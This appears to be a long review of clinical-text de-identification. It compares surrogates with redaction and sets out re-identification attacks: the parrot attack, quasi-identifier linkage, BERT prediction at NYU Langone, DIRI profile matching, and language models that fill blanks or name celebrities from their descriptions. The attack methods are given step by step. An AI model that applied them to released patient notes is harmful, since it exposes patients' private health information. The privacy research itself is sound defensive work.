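Human readers have to judge each name by how it looks. In 2019, Carrell's group tested an attack that uses software to narrow the search. They played both sides, with 800 real outpatient notes from a large healthcare system in Washington State. The defender ran a tagger, replaced what it found with surrogates, and released the notes. The attacker had only the released text and proceeded as follows:

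1. In half of the notes, the attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier by hand, without trying to separate leaks from surrogates.
2. The attacker trained a new tagger on those marks.
3. The attacker ran the new tagger on the other half of the notes.
4. The attacker read through the text that the new tagger had left unmarked. Anything there that looked like an identifier was a suspected leak.

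The attack works because most of the items marked in the first step are surrogates, and each surrogate replaced a real identifier that the defender's tagger found. The new tagger therefore learns mainly from the kinds of identifier that the defender's tagger could recognize, and it "parrots" that tagger by tending to miss the same kinds.

In Harold Quennell's note, a copied tagger would probably mark Martin Albrecht and Dr. Lindqvist, since names often appear in those positions. If it had seen few names like Rose at the start of a sentence, it would miss Rose, as the hospital's tagger did. The attacker would then read the unmarked words, rule out Parkinson's because it is a disease, and notice that the Rose in "Rose to collect him" must be a person.

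The attacker correctly identified 211 of the 310 leaks, or 68%, which is two and a half times the rate of the 2020 readers. It also wrongly flagged 191 surrogates, so its flags were right 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the readers. *h* falls to about 0.32. The attacker still could not be sure about any one name, since nearly half of those it flagged were surrogates. That uncertainty protects patients only if flagged names are hard to check, and an attacker who can look names up in a directory or a hospital system can check all 402.

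A more accurate copy would not necessarily make the attack stronger. A perfect tagger would mark the leaks along with the surrogates, leaving the attacker nothing to review. The attacker needs a tagger that misses the same identifiers as the defender's, and those misses can follow a regular pattern. The Dutch tagger, for example, often missed patients' first names when they appeared alone in clinical letters, because they did not appear that way in the radiology and pathology reports that made up most of its training data. An attacker who learned this would know where to look. If the hospital uses a publicly available tagger, the attacker may be able to run the same software on the release instead of training a copy.

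*The Text Beside the Image* (2026) also considers an attacker who runs a detector on the released text to find names that the defender failed to replace. It also describes frequency matching, which targets the surrogates themselves by comparing how often each one appears with how common real names are. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* warns that consistent replacement can expose leaks too, because when every other mention of a patient has the same surrogate, a single missed mention can stand out to an attacker.

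### Whether surrogates look real to software

If software detects surrogates more or less easily than real identifiers, an attacker can use the difference. Bao, Feng and colleagues measured this difference in an August 2026 preprint, *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*. They ran 11 detectors on documents before and after a commercial service, Guardian Layer, replaced identifiers with surrogates. The detectors were the rule-based tool Presidio, a tagger trained on the 2014 i2b2 records, and nine language models.

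For each of the 5,273 identifiers that the service replaced, Bao and colleagues checked whether each detector found the original value and whether it found the surrogate. On average, the detectors found the surrogates almost as often as the originals, with recall falling from 75.9% to 74.7%. The change varied by detector, from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 2.8.

They also filled the same positions with values from Faker, a free programming library that generates fake names, addresses and other data. This part of the test used four detectors and fewer documents. Three of the detectors have results for all three versions:

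| Detector | Original values | Guardian Layer surrogates | Faker surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 75.9% | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Tagger trained on i2b2 | 72.4% | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, a language model | 78.4% | 78.5% | 82.4% |

All three found Faker's values more often than the originals. Bao and colleagues explain that Faker produces very typical values, which are easier to recognize than those in the original documents. This weakens hiding, because an attacker searching the unmarked text can find leaks more easily when fewer surrogates remain there. In the example with 960 surrogates and 40 leaks, Qwen's recall figures imply that it would leave about 206 of Guardian Layer's surrogates unmarked, but only 169 of Faker's.

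The paper's results also indirectly support the idea behind the parrot attack. In the original documents, the 11 detectors found 75.9% of the identifiers that Guardian Layer replaced but only 59.3% of those it left alone, so different detectors tend to miss the same items. The gap was widest for dates, at 83.5% against 43.0%. Some of the identifiers that Guardian Layer left alone, such as usernames and generic places, were outside its scope, and this may explain part of the gap.

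Taken at face value, these figures imply that an attacker with an ordinary detector would gain only a small advantage. The detector would leave about 16 of the 40 leaks and 243 of the 960 surrogates unmarked. An unmarked identifier would then have a 6% chance of being a leak, compared with 4% for one picked at random. The parrot attack did much better. It used a tagger trained on the defender's own output and had a person review what the tagger left unmarked.

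Readers can sometimes tell surrogates from real identifiers even when recall is similar. Guardian Layer masked about three-quarters of email addresses with strings like "nxxxxx0". A detector may still mark such a string as an identifier, but any reader can see that it is not a real address. An ordinary-looking address in the same text would then be more likely to be real. When two of the authors examined a sample of 197 surrogates, they agreed that 65% were well formed and 23% were defective. They disagreed about most of the rest.

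A 2010 experiment by Yeniterzi and colleagues found a much larger difference. According to Bao and colleagues, a tagger trained on real identifiers had a recall of 97.8% on original records and 81.6% on records with surrogates. Those surrogates were harder to detect than real identifiers, which could also help an attacker, because the items such a tagger marks are more likely to be real.

Researchers affiliated with Custodian Labs, the company behind Guardian Layer, wrote the 2026 comparison. They disclose this, have released their data, and report some unflattering results. Guardian Layer replaced 78% of the identifiers in English clinical queries but only 52% in Spanish case reports. An identifier picked at random from the Spanish output would therefore have a 48% chance of being a leaked original. A more basic limitation is that the study used no real patient records. The Spanish reports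 supplied more than half of the results, and their identifiers were already invented, so the test mostly compared one set of surrogates with another.

### A hidden leak is still in the release

The three experiments by Carrell's group give very different values of *h*. The table applies each value to a tagger with 96% recall. The last column uses the leak formula, which assumes that misses are independent, to estimate how often the attacker would find at least one leak in a note with 20 identifiers.

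| Attacker | Share of leaks hidden (*h*) | Effective recall | Chance of finding a leak in a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers in the 2013 pilot | 0.90 | 99.6% | 8% |
| Hostile readers, 2020 | 0.73 | 98.9% | 19% |
| Parrot attack, 2019 | 0.32 | 97.3% | 42% |
| Any reader, after redaction | 0 | 96.0% | 56% |

Surrogates beat redaction in every row, but the benefit shrinks as the attacker improves. Under the parrot attack, a tagger would need a recall of about 98.5% to reach the 99% that Carrell and colleagues projected in 2013.

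The table doesn't cleanly compare attackers, because the experiments used different notes. The French experiment does, because all six people read the same documents, and the share of leaks they found ranged from none to almost half. *h* therefore depends on the attacker as well as the text. A hospital can't measure it once with a few volunteers and treat the result as a general measure of how safe its data is. It has to decide which attackers it is worried about and test with people who have similar knowledge and tools.

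Attackers' tools also improve after a hospital releases its notes. In 2019, the parrot attack required someone to mark identifiers in 400 notes by hand. Judging by the results on the Texas notes, a language model could now do much of that work. A hospital that relied on the 2013 estimate when it released notes could not take back every copy once a better attack appeared.

Some attackers don't need to tell leaks from surrogates. Suppose the tagger misses one mention of the surname Quennell in a release of 10,000 notes. A stranger who reads the notes may well take it for a surrogate. But a neighbor who knows that Harold Quennell was in the hospital that spring can search for the name. Because the surname is rare, the search will probably return only his note, however many surrogates the release contains.

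## Repeating a surrogate or varying it within a document

Most surrogate generators give a person the same false name throughout a document. NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, recommends this because it keeps the text readable. It is also the default in MIST, a de-identification tool from the research organization MITRE, according to the tool's *General Deidentification Customizations*.

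But consistent replacement can expose a name that the tagger missed. Suppose a note mentions a patient called Sandy seven times, and the tagger catches six. The software changes those six to Sara. A careful reader who sees Sandy once and Sara everywhere else will guess that Sandy is the real name.

*BRATsynthetic* (Osborne, O'Leary and colleagues, 2022) proposed giving the same person several surrogates, so that a real name missed by de-identification would not stand out. The group, based at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, published a fuller study in 2025, *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*.

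### Three ways to choose the next surrogate

At each mention the tagger marks, the group's software either repeats the last surrogate or draws a new one from a list. It draws a surrogate for the first mention. After that, it never draws again under the consistent strategy, draws every time under the random strategy, and draws half the time under the Markov strategy, which the group proposed. The Markov strategy is named after Markov chains, random processes in which each step depends only on the current state.

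| Strategy | Chance of a new draw | Surrogates for the six caught mentions | Uses of the most repeated surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0 | Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara | Counted as 0 |
| Random | 1 | Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah, Lin | 1 |
| Markov | 0.5 | Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria | 3 |

Each version of the note also contains the mention of Sandy that the tagger missed. Under the random strategy, Sandy is one of seven names that each appear once. If the tagger misses a second mention, Sandy stands out because it appears twice and every surrogate appears only once. The Markov strategy repeats some surrogates to allow for this. Maria appears three times, so Sandy could also appear three times without being the most common name.

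Osborne's group calls the number in the last column the maximum surrogate repeat size. If *M* is that number and *F* is the number of times the real name remains in the document, their rule is:

- the leak is hidden if *F* ≤ *M*;
- the leak is exposed if *F* > *M*.

*Synthetic Data and Large Language Model Applications* (Osborne, 2025) lists *M* as 0 for the consistent strategy, although the rule, taken literally, would give 6 because Sara appears six times. The group counts every leak under this strategy as exposed, since a reader who knows that each person has only one surrogate can tell that a second name is real.

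The order of the surrogates also matters. In the sequence "Maria, Sandy, Maria", an attacker who knows how the software works would notice that Sandy interrupts a run of the same name. Osborne and colleagues therefore scatter the repeated surrogates through the document.

The Markov strategy protects people less when their names appear only a few times. If the tagger catches two mentions and misses a third, the two caught mentions have an even chance of getting the same surrogate. If they do, the reader sees one name twice and another once, as under consistent replacement.

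### Leakage in the Alabama and MIMIC notes

Osborne and colleagues tested the strategies by simulation on a set of MIMIC discharge summaries and on 3,617 documents from 165 Alabama patients, covering every available note from 2014 to 2021. They assumed that a tagger would miss 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the identifiers, chose the missed identifiers at random, and applied their counting rule. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

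The simulation covers only what the group calls critical identifiers and leaves out dates, places and doctors' names. Critical identifiers include patients' names, phone numbers, email addresses and medical record numbers, any one of which could identify a patient and oblige the hospital to disclose a breach.

| Miss rate | Alabama documents with an exposed leak: consistent | Markov |
|---|---|---|
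| 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 57.7% |

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the second pair of figures for a miss rate of 0.5%, which must be a misprint. The Alabama documents contain 388 critical identifiers on average. If every document had exactly that many, the leak formula would give

1 − (1 − 0.005)^388 ≈ 86%,

and variation in length can only lower the average. A figure of 94.2% is therefore impossible at 0.5%. The 2022 version gives the miss rate as 5%, which fits.

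Much of the drop from 27.1% to 0.1% comes from the counting rule. At a 0.1% miss rate, a document with 388 identifiers has fewer than one miss on average, so most of the leaking documents contain only one real identifier. Under the consistent strategy, the rule always counts a single leak as exposed, but under the Markov strategy, one repeat of any surrogate is enough to hide it.

The Markov strategy does much worse at 5% because repeats increase far more slowly than misses. For a name that appears *n* times, the longest run of one surrogate is typically about log₂(*n*) + ⅓. Doubling the number of mentions therefore adds only about one repeat, but it doubles the number of misses.

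| Mentions of the name | Typical longest run | Expected misses at 1% | Expected misses at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 400 | 9 | 4 | 20 |

A hospital could hide more missed names by raising the chance of repeating a surrogate, and Osborne and colleagues suggest setting that chance according to the expected number of misses. But raising it also brings the result closer to consistent replacement, where a missed real name stands out beside the single surrogate.

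The MIMIC summaries leaked much less often under every strategy. They contain 6.8 critical identifiers on average, compared with 356 in the Alabama discharge summaries, where a footer on every page repeats the patient's name and record number. A simple rule for that footer could remove most of these repeats before anyone chose a replacement strategy.

The difference in length also limits one of the group's main conclusions, that changing the replacement strategy can protect patients more than cutting the tagger's miss rate from 5% to 1%. Better detection helps much more with short notes. With consistent replacement, the typical Alabama document, which has 224 critical identifiers, would almost certainly leak at a 5% miss rate and about 89% of the time at 1%. For a note with seven identifiers, the same improvement would cut the chance of a leak from 30% to 7%.

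### Effects on information extraction

Varying a patient's surrogate name within a note makes the note harder to follow. Das and colleagues, who built G-RELIC to keep surrogates consistent, would count the Markov strategy's output as a failure because one person appears under several names. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne's group tested whether the variation also makes software worse at extracting medical facts.

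Their main test used 3,295 notes from 59 patients in a study of opioid use disorder. They trained BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, to find relevant terms and determine whether each one concerns the patient or someone else, when it happened relative to the note, and whether it is negated. The first of these three tasks seemed the most vulnerable, since the patient's name may change halfway through a note. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1.

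| Task | Original text | Labels such as [NAME] | Consistent | Random | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding terms | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Patient or someone else | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Timing | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| Denial | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.972 |

The replacement strategy made little difference, even to determining whom a finding concerns. Clinical notes often say "patient" or leave out the subject, so the model may rarely need the name. The group also took a passed Shapiro–Wilk test to mean that the strategies performed equally well, but that test only checks whether values follow a bell curve and cannot show equal performance.

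Older tools made some errors. One of them, a commercial program that searches notes for genetic markers such as "ER" (estrogen receptor, but also emergency room), gave different results in five of 144 documents. Replacing "UAB ER" with "ACH ER" in a psychiatric note made the program report a marker that was not there. In Osborne's slides, changing the same phrase to "EBI ER" or "CMC ER" caused no error. Under the Markov strategy, the program also found two false markers in a note that said the patient was "recently seen in ER on 4/4", where only the date should have changed. The consistent strategy altered the results in two documents, the random strategy in two and the Markov strategy in three, so varying the names was not the main cause.

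The group also ran MedSpacy, a free toolkit for clinical text, on the opioid notes and measured how far the overall mix of its outputs moved from the mix on the original text, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum). They write that every difference was below 0.0001, but their table shows 0.05 for splitting text into words and 0.09 for finding medical terms. These two differences were almost identical for all three strategies, so they come from using surrogates at all. The output of the toolkit's context rules, which judge things like whom a condition concerns, changed more under the Markov strategy than under the consistent one, but only by about 0.00001.

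None of these tasks required the software to work out which mentions refer to the same person. Osborne and colleagues expected that task to suffer most but did not test it.

### Weaknesses in the counting rule

The leakage figures describe an attacker who counts names and does nothing else. Nobody read the notes and tried to find the leaks.

The rule makes consistent replacement look worse than it is against ordinary readers because it assumes that they spot every leak. The hostile readers in the 2020 experiment found only 27% of the leaks among surrogates. At a 0.1% miss rate, an attacker with that success rate would find a leak in at most about 10% of the Alabama documents, compared with 27.1% in the simulation. A second name in a note may also belong to someone else. Harold Quennell's note mentions his daughter Rose only once, so it contains no surrogate for her that would suggest "Rose"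 is real, and varying the surrogates would not protect her.

The rule also makes the Markov strategy look better than it is, because it treats every leak below the threshold as perfectly hidden. A reader might still pick out a real name by its spelling or its position in the note.

#### Repeated misses of the same name

The simulation places misses at random, but taggers tend to miss the same names repeatedly. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* reports that a tagger with 99% recall missed nine names in the 2014 i2b2 test set, apart from a few initials and other fragments. All nine were also ordinary words, such as "Guy" and "Strong".

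Suppose a note mentions a patient named Strong twelve times and the tagger misses eight of the mentions. Surrogates replace only the other four, so no surrogate can appear more than four times. Strong still appears eight times, so the Markov strategy fails whichever surrogates are drawn. The Alabama footers carry a similar risk, since a tagger that fails on one footer will probably fail on the next.

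A test by Simancek and Vydiswaran (2024) is more informative on this point because it used a real tagger's misses instead of simulated ones. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* reports that they de-identified 400 discharge summaries and that the average rate of name leakage was 13.1% with random replacement and 3.8% with Markov replacement. The Markov strategy's advantage over random replacement therefore does not depend on the simulation's scattered misses. The comparison does not show how much better the Markov strategy is than consistent replacement, which most existing tools use.

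#### Several notes about one patient

The Markov software chooses surrogates separately for each document. Suppose a release includes 20 notes about Sandy, each with six replaced mentions of the name and one missed mention. Every leak might pass unnoticed in its own note. But an attacker who combined the notes would see Sandy 20 times, while the 120 replaced mentions would be spread over dozens of surrogates, none of which is likely to appear nearly as often. Researchers who study how a disease develops need notes grouped by patient, which would make the names easy to count.

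The group's patient-level results do not capture this attack. They count a patient as exposed only if at least one document is exposed by itself, so the name Sandy could go unnoticed in all 20 notes and the patient would count as safe. Consistent replacement is also vulnerable if it picks new surrogates for each document, as MIST does by default, because Sandy then recurs across notes while the surrogate changes. MIST can keep surrogates the same across a whole batch, but the 20 missed mentions of Sandy would then stand out against 120 mentions of Sara.

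Another of the group's calculations shows that the protection runs out quickly when documents are pooled. It compares the expected number of real identifiers left in a collection with the average number of times a surrogate repeats, which is 1.015 for the random strategy and 2.028 for the Markov strategy. At a 1% miss rate and 15 identifiers per document, the expected number passes the random strategy's average at the seventh document and the Markov strategy's at the fourteenth. Osborne and colleagues say that a strategy covering all of a patient's documents would be desirable, but they have not built one.

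#### Attacks that do not count names

Varying the surrogates does not directly counter the parrot attack, in which the attacker looks for names that a copied tagger leaves unmarked. If the copy fails to mark Sandy because "sandy" is also an adjective, the attacker can find the name in the unmarked text no matter how often the surrogate Maria appears.

An attacker could also exploit the fact that the group's program draws its surrogate names from Faker, whose lists are public. The attacker could cross off every name in a document that appears on those lists and treat the rest as probably real. Sandy might stay hidden because it could be on the lists too, but a rare surname like Quennell would probably be exposed. The group plans to let hospitals supply private lists. Dates and random record numbers don't have this weakness because the software doesn't take them from a list.

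In the published review record of the 2025 paper *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, a reviewer asked for tests against parrot attacks and language models. The group agreed that such tests would be useful but left them to future work. Another reviewer asked about human evaluation. The group had no measurements and reported only the program developers' impression that the Markov strategy made re-identification hardest.

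The evidence therefore supports the Markov strategy mainly when documents are released individually, the tagger misses few mentions of each name, and the attacker compares how often names appear. Osborne and colleagues want a person to check the notes before release, in addition to the tagger and varied surrogates, partly because a description of an unusual accident or a rare occupation can identify a patient even if the tagger catches every name.

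## Re-identification from the details that surrogates leave in place

Even a tagger with perfect recall would leave the patient's story in the note. With every identifier replaced, Harold Quennell's note still describes a 67-year-old man with Parkinson's who spent three days in the hospital with chest pain. Other notes contain far more distinctive details. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken elevator. Taggers are built to find names, dates, numbers and places, so they would not flag the broken elevator.

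In *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, Evert (2025) illustrates the problem with an invented court case. Dr. Emmett Brown, a retired scientist, misses a turn in a silver DeLorean and crashes through a garden fence. Surrogates turn Brown into Prof. John Cage and the DeLorean into a BMW, but the text still describes a retired scientist who drove through a fence one Wednesday afternoon. Anyone who read about the crash in a local newspaper could recognize the case.

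Ford and colleagues describe a study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, which found that patients were easier to identify when the data included several records about them. Members of the public who discussed the study thought that details such as children's ages should be shared only when necessary for the research.

People can also be identified by what they write and how they write it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes software that uses language models to match pseudonymous online profiles belonging to the same person. The software found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. Clinical notes are harder to link to patients this way because doctors and nurses write them, so the phrasing points mainly to the clinician. That could still help an attacker work out which hospital or ward a note came from.

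### Linkage

Linkage means matching a de-identified record to a named one through details that appear in both. These details are often quasi-identifiers, which don't identify anyone on their own but can in combination. The best-known combination is sex, birth date and postcode, which Sweeney estimated in 2000 to be unique for 87% of Americans. Sweeney also used public records to find the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a data set without names.

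Surrogate replacement breaks that combination by shifting the birth date and replacing the postcode, but it leaves other combinations intact. Suppose a hospital releases one note for each of 10,000 patients. A neighbor knows that Harold Quennell was admitted that spring and knows three other things about him.

| What the neighbor knows | Patients who still match |
|---|---|
| He is in the release | 10,000 |
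| He is a man | 4,800 |
| He is 67 | 96 |
| He has Parkinson's | 1 |

The counts are invented, but all three details remain in the surrogate version of the note, where "collect him" shows his sex. The neighbor can read about Harold's chest pain without finding a leaked identifier.

If three patients had matched, the neighbor would have had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. A data set is called *k*-anonymous if at least *k* people always match, whichever quasi-identifiers an attacker uses. A hospital can check this for a table with fixed columns, but Evert argues that nobody can estimate *k* for free text, because nobody can list everything a reader might already know.

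### Predicting the missing details at NYU Langone

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the particular patient and predicts the quasi-identifiers from the note. They used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and redacted them with Philter. They did not use surrogates. The attack had four steps:

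1. Using notes from 80% of the patients, the attacker trains BERT models to predict six facts: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they live in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note.
2. The attacker runs the models on notes from patients they have not seen.
3. The attacker searches a database of all the patients for everyone who fits the predictions.
4. The attacker picks one of those people at random.

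The re-identification risk is the chance that this pick is right:

risk = P(the patient is in the matching group) × 1 / (size of the group).

If the group includes the right patient 20% of the time and contains 100 people, the risk is 0.2%. The attacker can also accept a model's second or third choice for some facts, which makes the group larger but more likely to include the patient. Jiang and colleagues tried every such setting, and the highest risk was 0.34%, or about one note in 300. An attacker who ignored the notes and guessed the most common answers would have reached at most 0.0091%.

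The models identified the patient's sex with more than 99.7% accuracy. They beat chance on all six facts after training on only 1,000 notes.

This attacker has thousands of notes with the correct answers attached and a complete patient database that includes the month of each patient's note, which is far more data than most outsiders could get. But the six facts are crude. They allow 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 combinations, so on average about 30 of the 170,283 patients share each one. Even if the attacker predicted all six facts perfectly for everyone, picking at random among the matching patients would be right about once per combination, or at most 5,760 times in 170,283 (3.4%). The 0.34% is about a tenth of that maximum. It is also an average, and the attacker never searched the database by diagnosis. A patient with a rare disease could face a much higher risk from someone who did.

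Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% risk to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. To expose that many, an attacker would need a complete patient list for each hospital and would need to know which hospital each note came from. In a single national database, many more people would share each combination of details, so the risk per person would fall.

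Another of their tests is more troubling for de-identification because it measures how much redaction removes. They trained models to predict a patient's borough from different versions of the notes and scored the models on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Text available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| Redacted note | 78.4 |
| Original note | 82.8 |

Redaction barely lowered the score. Missed identifiers may explain part of this, since Philter missed 8.5% of identifiers in Burkin's nursing notes. But the attack did better than chance with the diagnosis alone, and no surrogate rule replaces diagnoses. Surrogates probably wouldn't have weakened the attack much either, because a model trained on notes with invented places would learn to ignore the places.

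### Matching notes to patient profiles

An older system, DIRI, matches each note directly to a patient's profile, without the separate predictions. Morris, Campion and colleagues (*DIRI*, 2024) built it with records of heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. One neural network converts a note into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a profile containing fields such as sex, birth date, address and record number. Training adjusts both networks until each note's numbers resemble those of the right profile. To identify a new note, the software picks the profile whose numbers are most similar. Morris and colleagues retrained the system for each de-identification tool they tested, so it could learn to exploit that tool's mistakes.

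The most effective tool, a version of BERT trained on clinical text, masked more than 20% of the words, but DIRI still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

That is much higher than the 0.34% at NYU, but the profiles were richer and the notes were not typical. When Morris and colleagues used the first note on file for each patient, DIRI was right only 5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 90% on lightly masked text after they chose notes that repeated as many profile fields as possible and gave DIRI more of each note.

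Quasi-identifiers explained about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes, so not all of the 9% came from the patients' stories. In one case, age, sex and city were enough because no other patient in the database shared all three. That match depended partly on a leak, since software that caught the city would have replaced it with a surrogate. Morris and colleagues replaced masked words with asterisks and left surrogates to future work. They suggest that hospitals check notes with DIRI before release and mask more text until the share of matched notes falls below a chosen limit, such as 1%.

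### Filling in the blanks

An attacker can also try to restore the removed text. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tried this on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each blank, their software searches background documents for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to guess the missing words. The software inserts each guess into the judgment before moving on to the next blank.

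A wrong guess can therefore cause errors in later guesses. To reduce this, Charpentier and Lison ran the attack several times, filling the blanks in a different order each time, and added up the probabilities the model gave each answer. If Oslo gets a probability of 0.6 in one run and Bergen gets 0.5 and 0.4 in two others, Bergen is chosen because its total is 0.9. They also tried a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

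| Share of blanks restored exactly | General library | Library with the original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one run from top to bottom | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Standard model, several orders combined | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning model, one run from top to bottom | 12.9% | 51.3% |
| Reasoning model, several orders combined | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Both techniques helped, but the library mattered far more. Even the general library held legal reports and summaries of the same cases, which is more than an attacker would find about most patients. Restoring a blank does not by itself identify a person, although it may supply a quasi-identifier for linkage. The models had only four billion parameters, so larger ones might restore more. If the text contained surrogates instead of blanks, the attacker would first have to decide which details were false.

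### Celebrities and ordinary people

Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, tested whether surrogates can mislead a language model that knows a lot about the person described. They used 1,080 short descriptions of 20 celebrities, including Adele and David Beckham, that volunteers had written for an earlier study. A tool called Textwash had already replaced the identifying details with labels. Patsakis and Lykousas removed the labels and asked GPT-3.5 to name each person. They then filled the gaps with surrogates from Faker, using the same one each time a detail recurred, and asked again.

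| Text given to GPT-3.5 | Right on first guess | Right within two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted | 72.6% | 79.7% |
| Surrogates, same prompt | 0% | Not reported |
| Surrogates, with a warning about false details | 50.4% | 57.3% |

Human volunteers had identified only 26% of the redacted descriptions. Given descriptions with surrogates and the original prompt, GPT-3.5 either repeated the false names or replied that the person could not exist. The software replaced every number with a random one from 1 to 10, so one description was of a married ten-year-old with two children. The new prompt instructed the model to ignore names, dates and numbers and focus on details such as the person's career and achievements.

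The paper gives the second-guess result for this prompt as "75 (69.44%)", but 75 of 1,080 is 6.94%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Adding those 75 to the 544 correct first guesses gives 619, which matches the 57.3% in the table.

Surrogates still gave some protection after the warning, since the first-guess rate remained 22 points below the rate for redacted text. But an attacker undid most of the protection just by rewriting the prompt, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5.

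Removing more of the story is difficult too. Patsakis and Lykousas took the 784 descriptions that GPT-3.5 had identified after redaction and asked it to list every identifying word in the originals. After they deleted those words, the model still identified 59% of the people.

Famous people are easy to re-identify. A model's training data probably includes thousands of pages about Adele, and the prompt narrowed the search to celebrities. The volunteers also wrote down what the public already knows, while a clinical note mostly records things that appear nowhere else. *Textwash* (2022) reports that the tool protected practically all descriptions of people who were not famous and 82% of descriptions of very famous people. One song title or a mention of recent weight loss could be enough to identify a celebrity.

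Evert found a similar difference in German court judgments. Six people spent up to 35 minutes on each of ten judgments, chosen because they contained many risky quasi-identifiers. They identified no individuals, but they worked out an insurance company from the format of a reference number and a city from its rent index. They also made many false matches, including one to a press report of a similar accident exactly a month away from the right date. In a separate test, Evert's team put realistic surrogates into 17 judgments from more prominent cases. Attackers succeeded with a few, mostly because newspapers had covered the cases.

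A patient whose accident made the local news is therefore easier to re-identify than one whose illness did not, even if their notes contain equally unusual details.

### Doctors reading notes from their own ward

The people who treated a patient are the most likely to recognize the patient's story. *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* (Meystre, Shen and colleagues, 2014) tested this at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City. The researchers took discharge summaries for 86 patients who had been in the hospital one to three months earlier and replaced the identifiers with surrogates. Nineteen doctors from the same department read the summaries in 188 interviews.

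Three doctors thought they recognized a total of four patients from details such as a procedure, a diagnosis or a scan. In each case they either gave the wrong name or could not remember one. None of the 86 patients was correctly identified, so the true identification rate for such readers is probably below about 3.5%.

But many of the doctors may never have met the patients whose summaries they read. Six of the 19 had worked in the department for only two weeks in the previous six months. The five senior doctors had worked there full-time, but none of them reported recognizing anyone. The doctors also relied on memory alone, whereas the clinician who identified two patients in the French experiment had searched the hospital's record system using real dates that had leaked. An insider with access to such records can look up a half-remembered case, and is therefore much more dangerous than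 this test suggests.

### Known attacks and access controls

Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Researchers carried out most of these attacks as demonstrations, usually on data that did not meet any recognized de-identification standard. The one attack on data that did meet a standard identified about 0.013% of people, or one in 7,700. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient who has been identified or harmed through MIMIC, which thousands of researchers have used.

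These counts leave out unpublished attacks, and a neighbor or employer who recognizes someone in a data set has no reason to announce it.

Ford and colleagues recommend keeping de-identified notes in a secure data environment, where approved researchers work on the hospital's own system. Staff vet each project, monitor what researchers do, check results before they leave and can block outside data from coming in. These controls would stop an attacker from running the NYU attack against an outside list of patients. An approved researcher could still recognize an acquaintance, but would have to break an agreement to use the discovery.

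They estimate the remaining risk by multiplying three probabilities:

P(re-identification) = P(a leak) × P(the attacker spots it) × P(the attacker gains access).

They put the last two close to zero and conclude that the overall risk is extremely low. The parrot attack, which found 68% of leaks, contradicts their estimate for the second. The formula also starts with a leaked identifier, so it gives a risk of zero for any patient whose identifiers the software replaced perfectly, which could include the patient with the broken elevator. The argument for access controls is stronger than the formula, because limiting who can read the notes reduces every kind of attack. At least one of Ford and colleagues is affiliated with Akrivia Health, a company that runs an environment with such controls.

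### Rewriting the whole text with noise

Differential privacy, which the French paper applied to dates, can also protect the rest of a note. In *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this on 102 intensive-care notes. The simpler one, metric differential privacy, represents each word as a point in space, with similar words close together. It moves the point by a random amount and replaces the original word with the one nearest the new position. "Parkinson's" might become "epilepsy", or something unrelated if the noise is large.

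As with dates, the method *A* must limit how much its output reveals, but here the limit loosens as two original words *x* and *x*′ get further apart:

Pr[*A*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ *e*^(ε × *d*(*x*, *x*′)) × Pr[*A*(*x*′) = *y*],

where *y* is any output word and *d* is the distance between the two original words. A smaller ε again means stronger protection. Unlike a surrogate rule, this limit holds whatever the attacker already knows, and it covers diagnoses and jobs as well as names. The second method, RANTEXT, draws each replacement from a random list of nearby words.

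Miranda and colleagues then trained models on the rewritten notes to tell drugs from disorders and to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder or was treating it. The scores below run from 0 to 1. For the methods that add noise, each score is the best result at any ε from 8 to 1,024.

| Training text | Drug or disorder | Cause or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Redacted by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
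| Metric differential privacy | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| RANTEXT | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Redacted first, then metric differential privacy | 0.45 | 0.27 |
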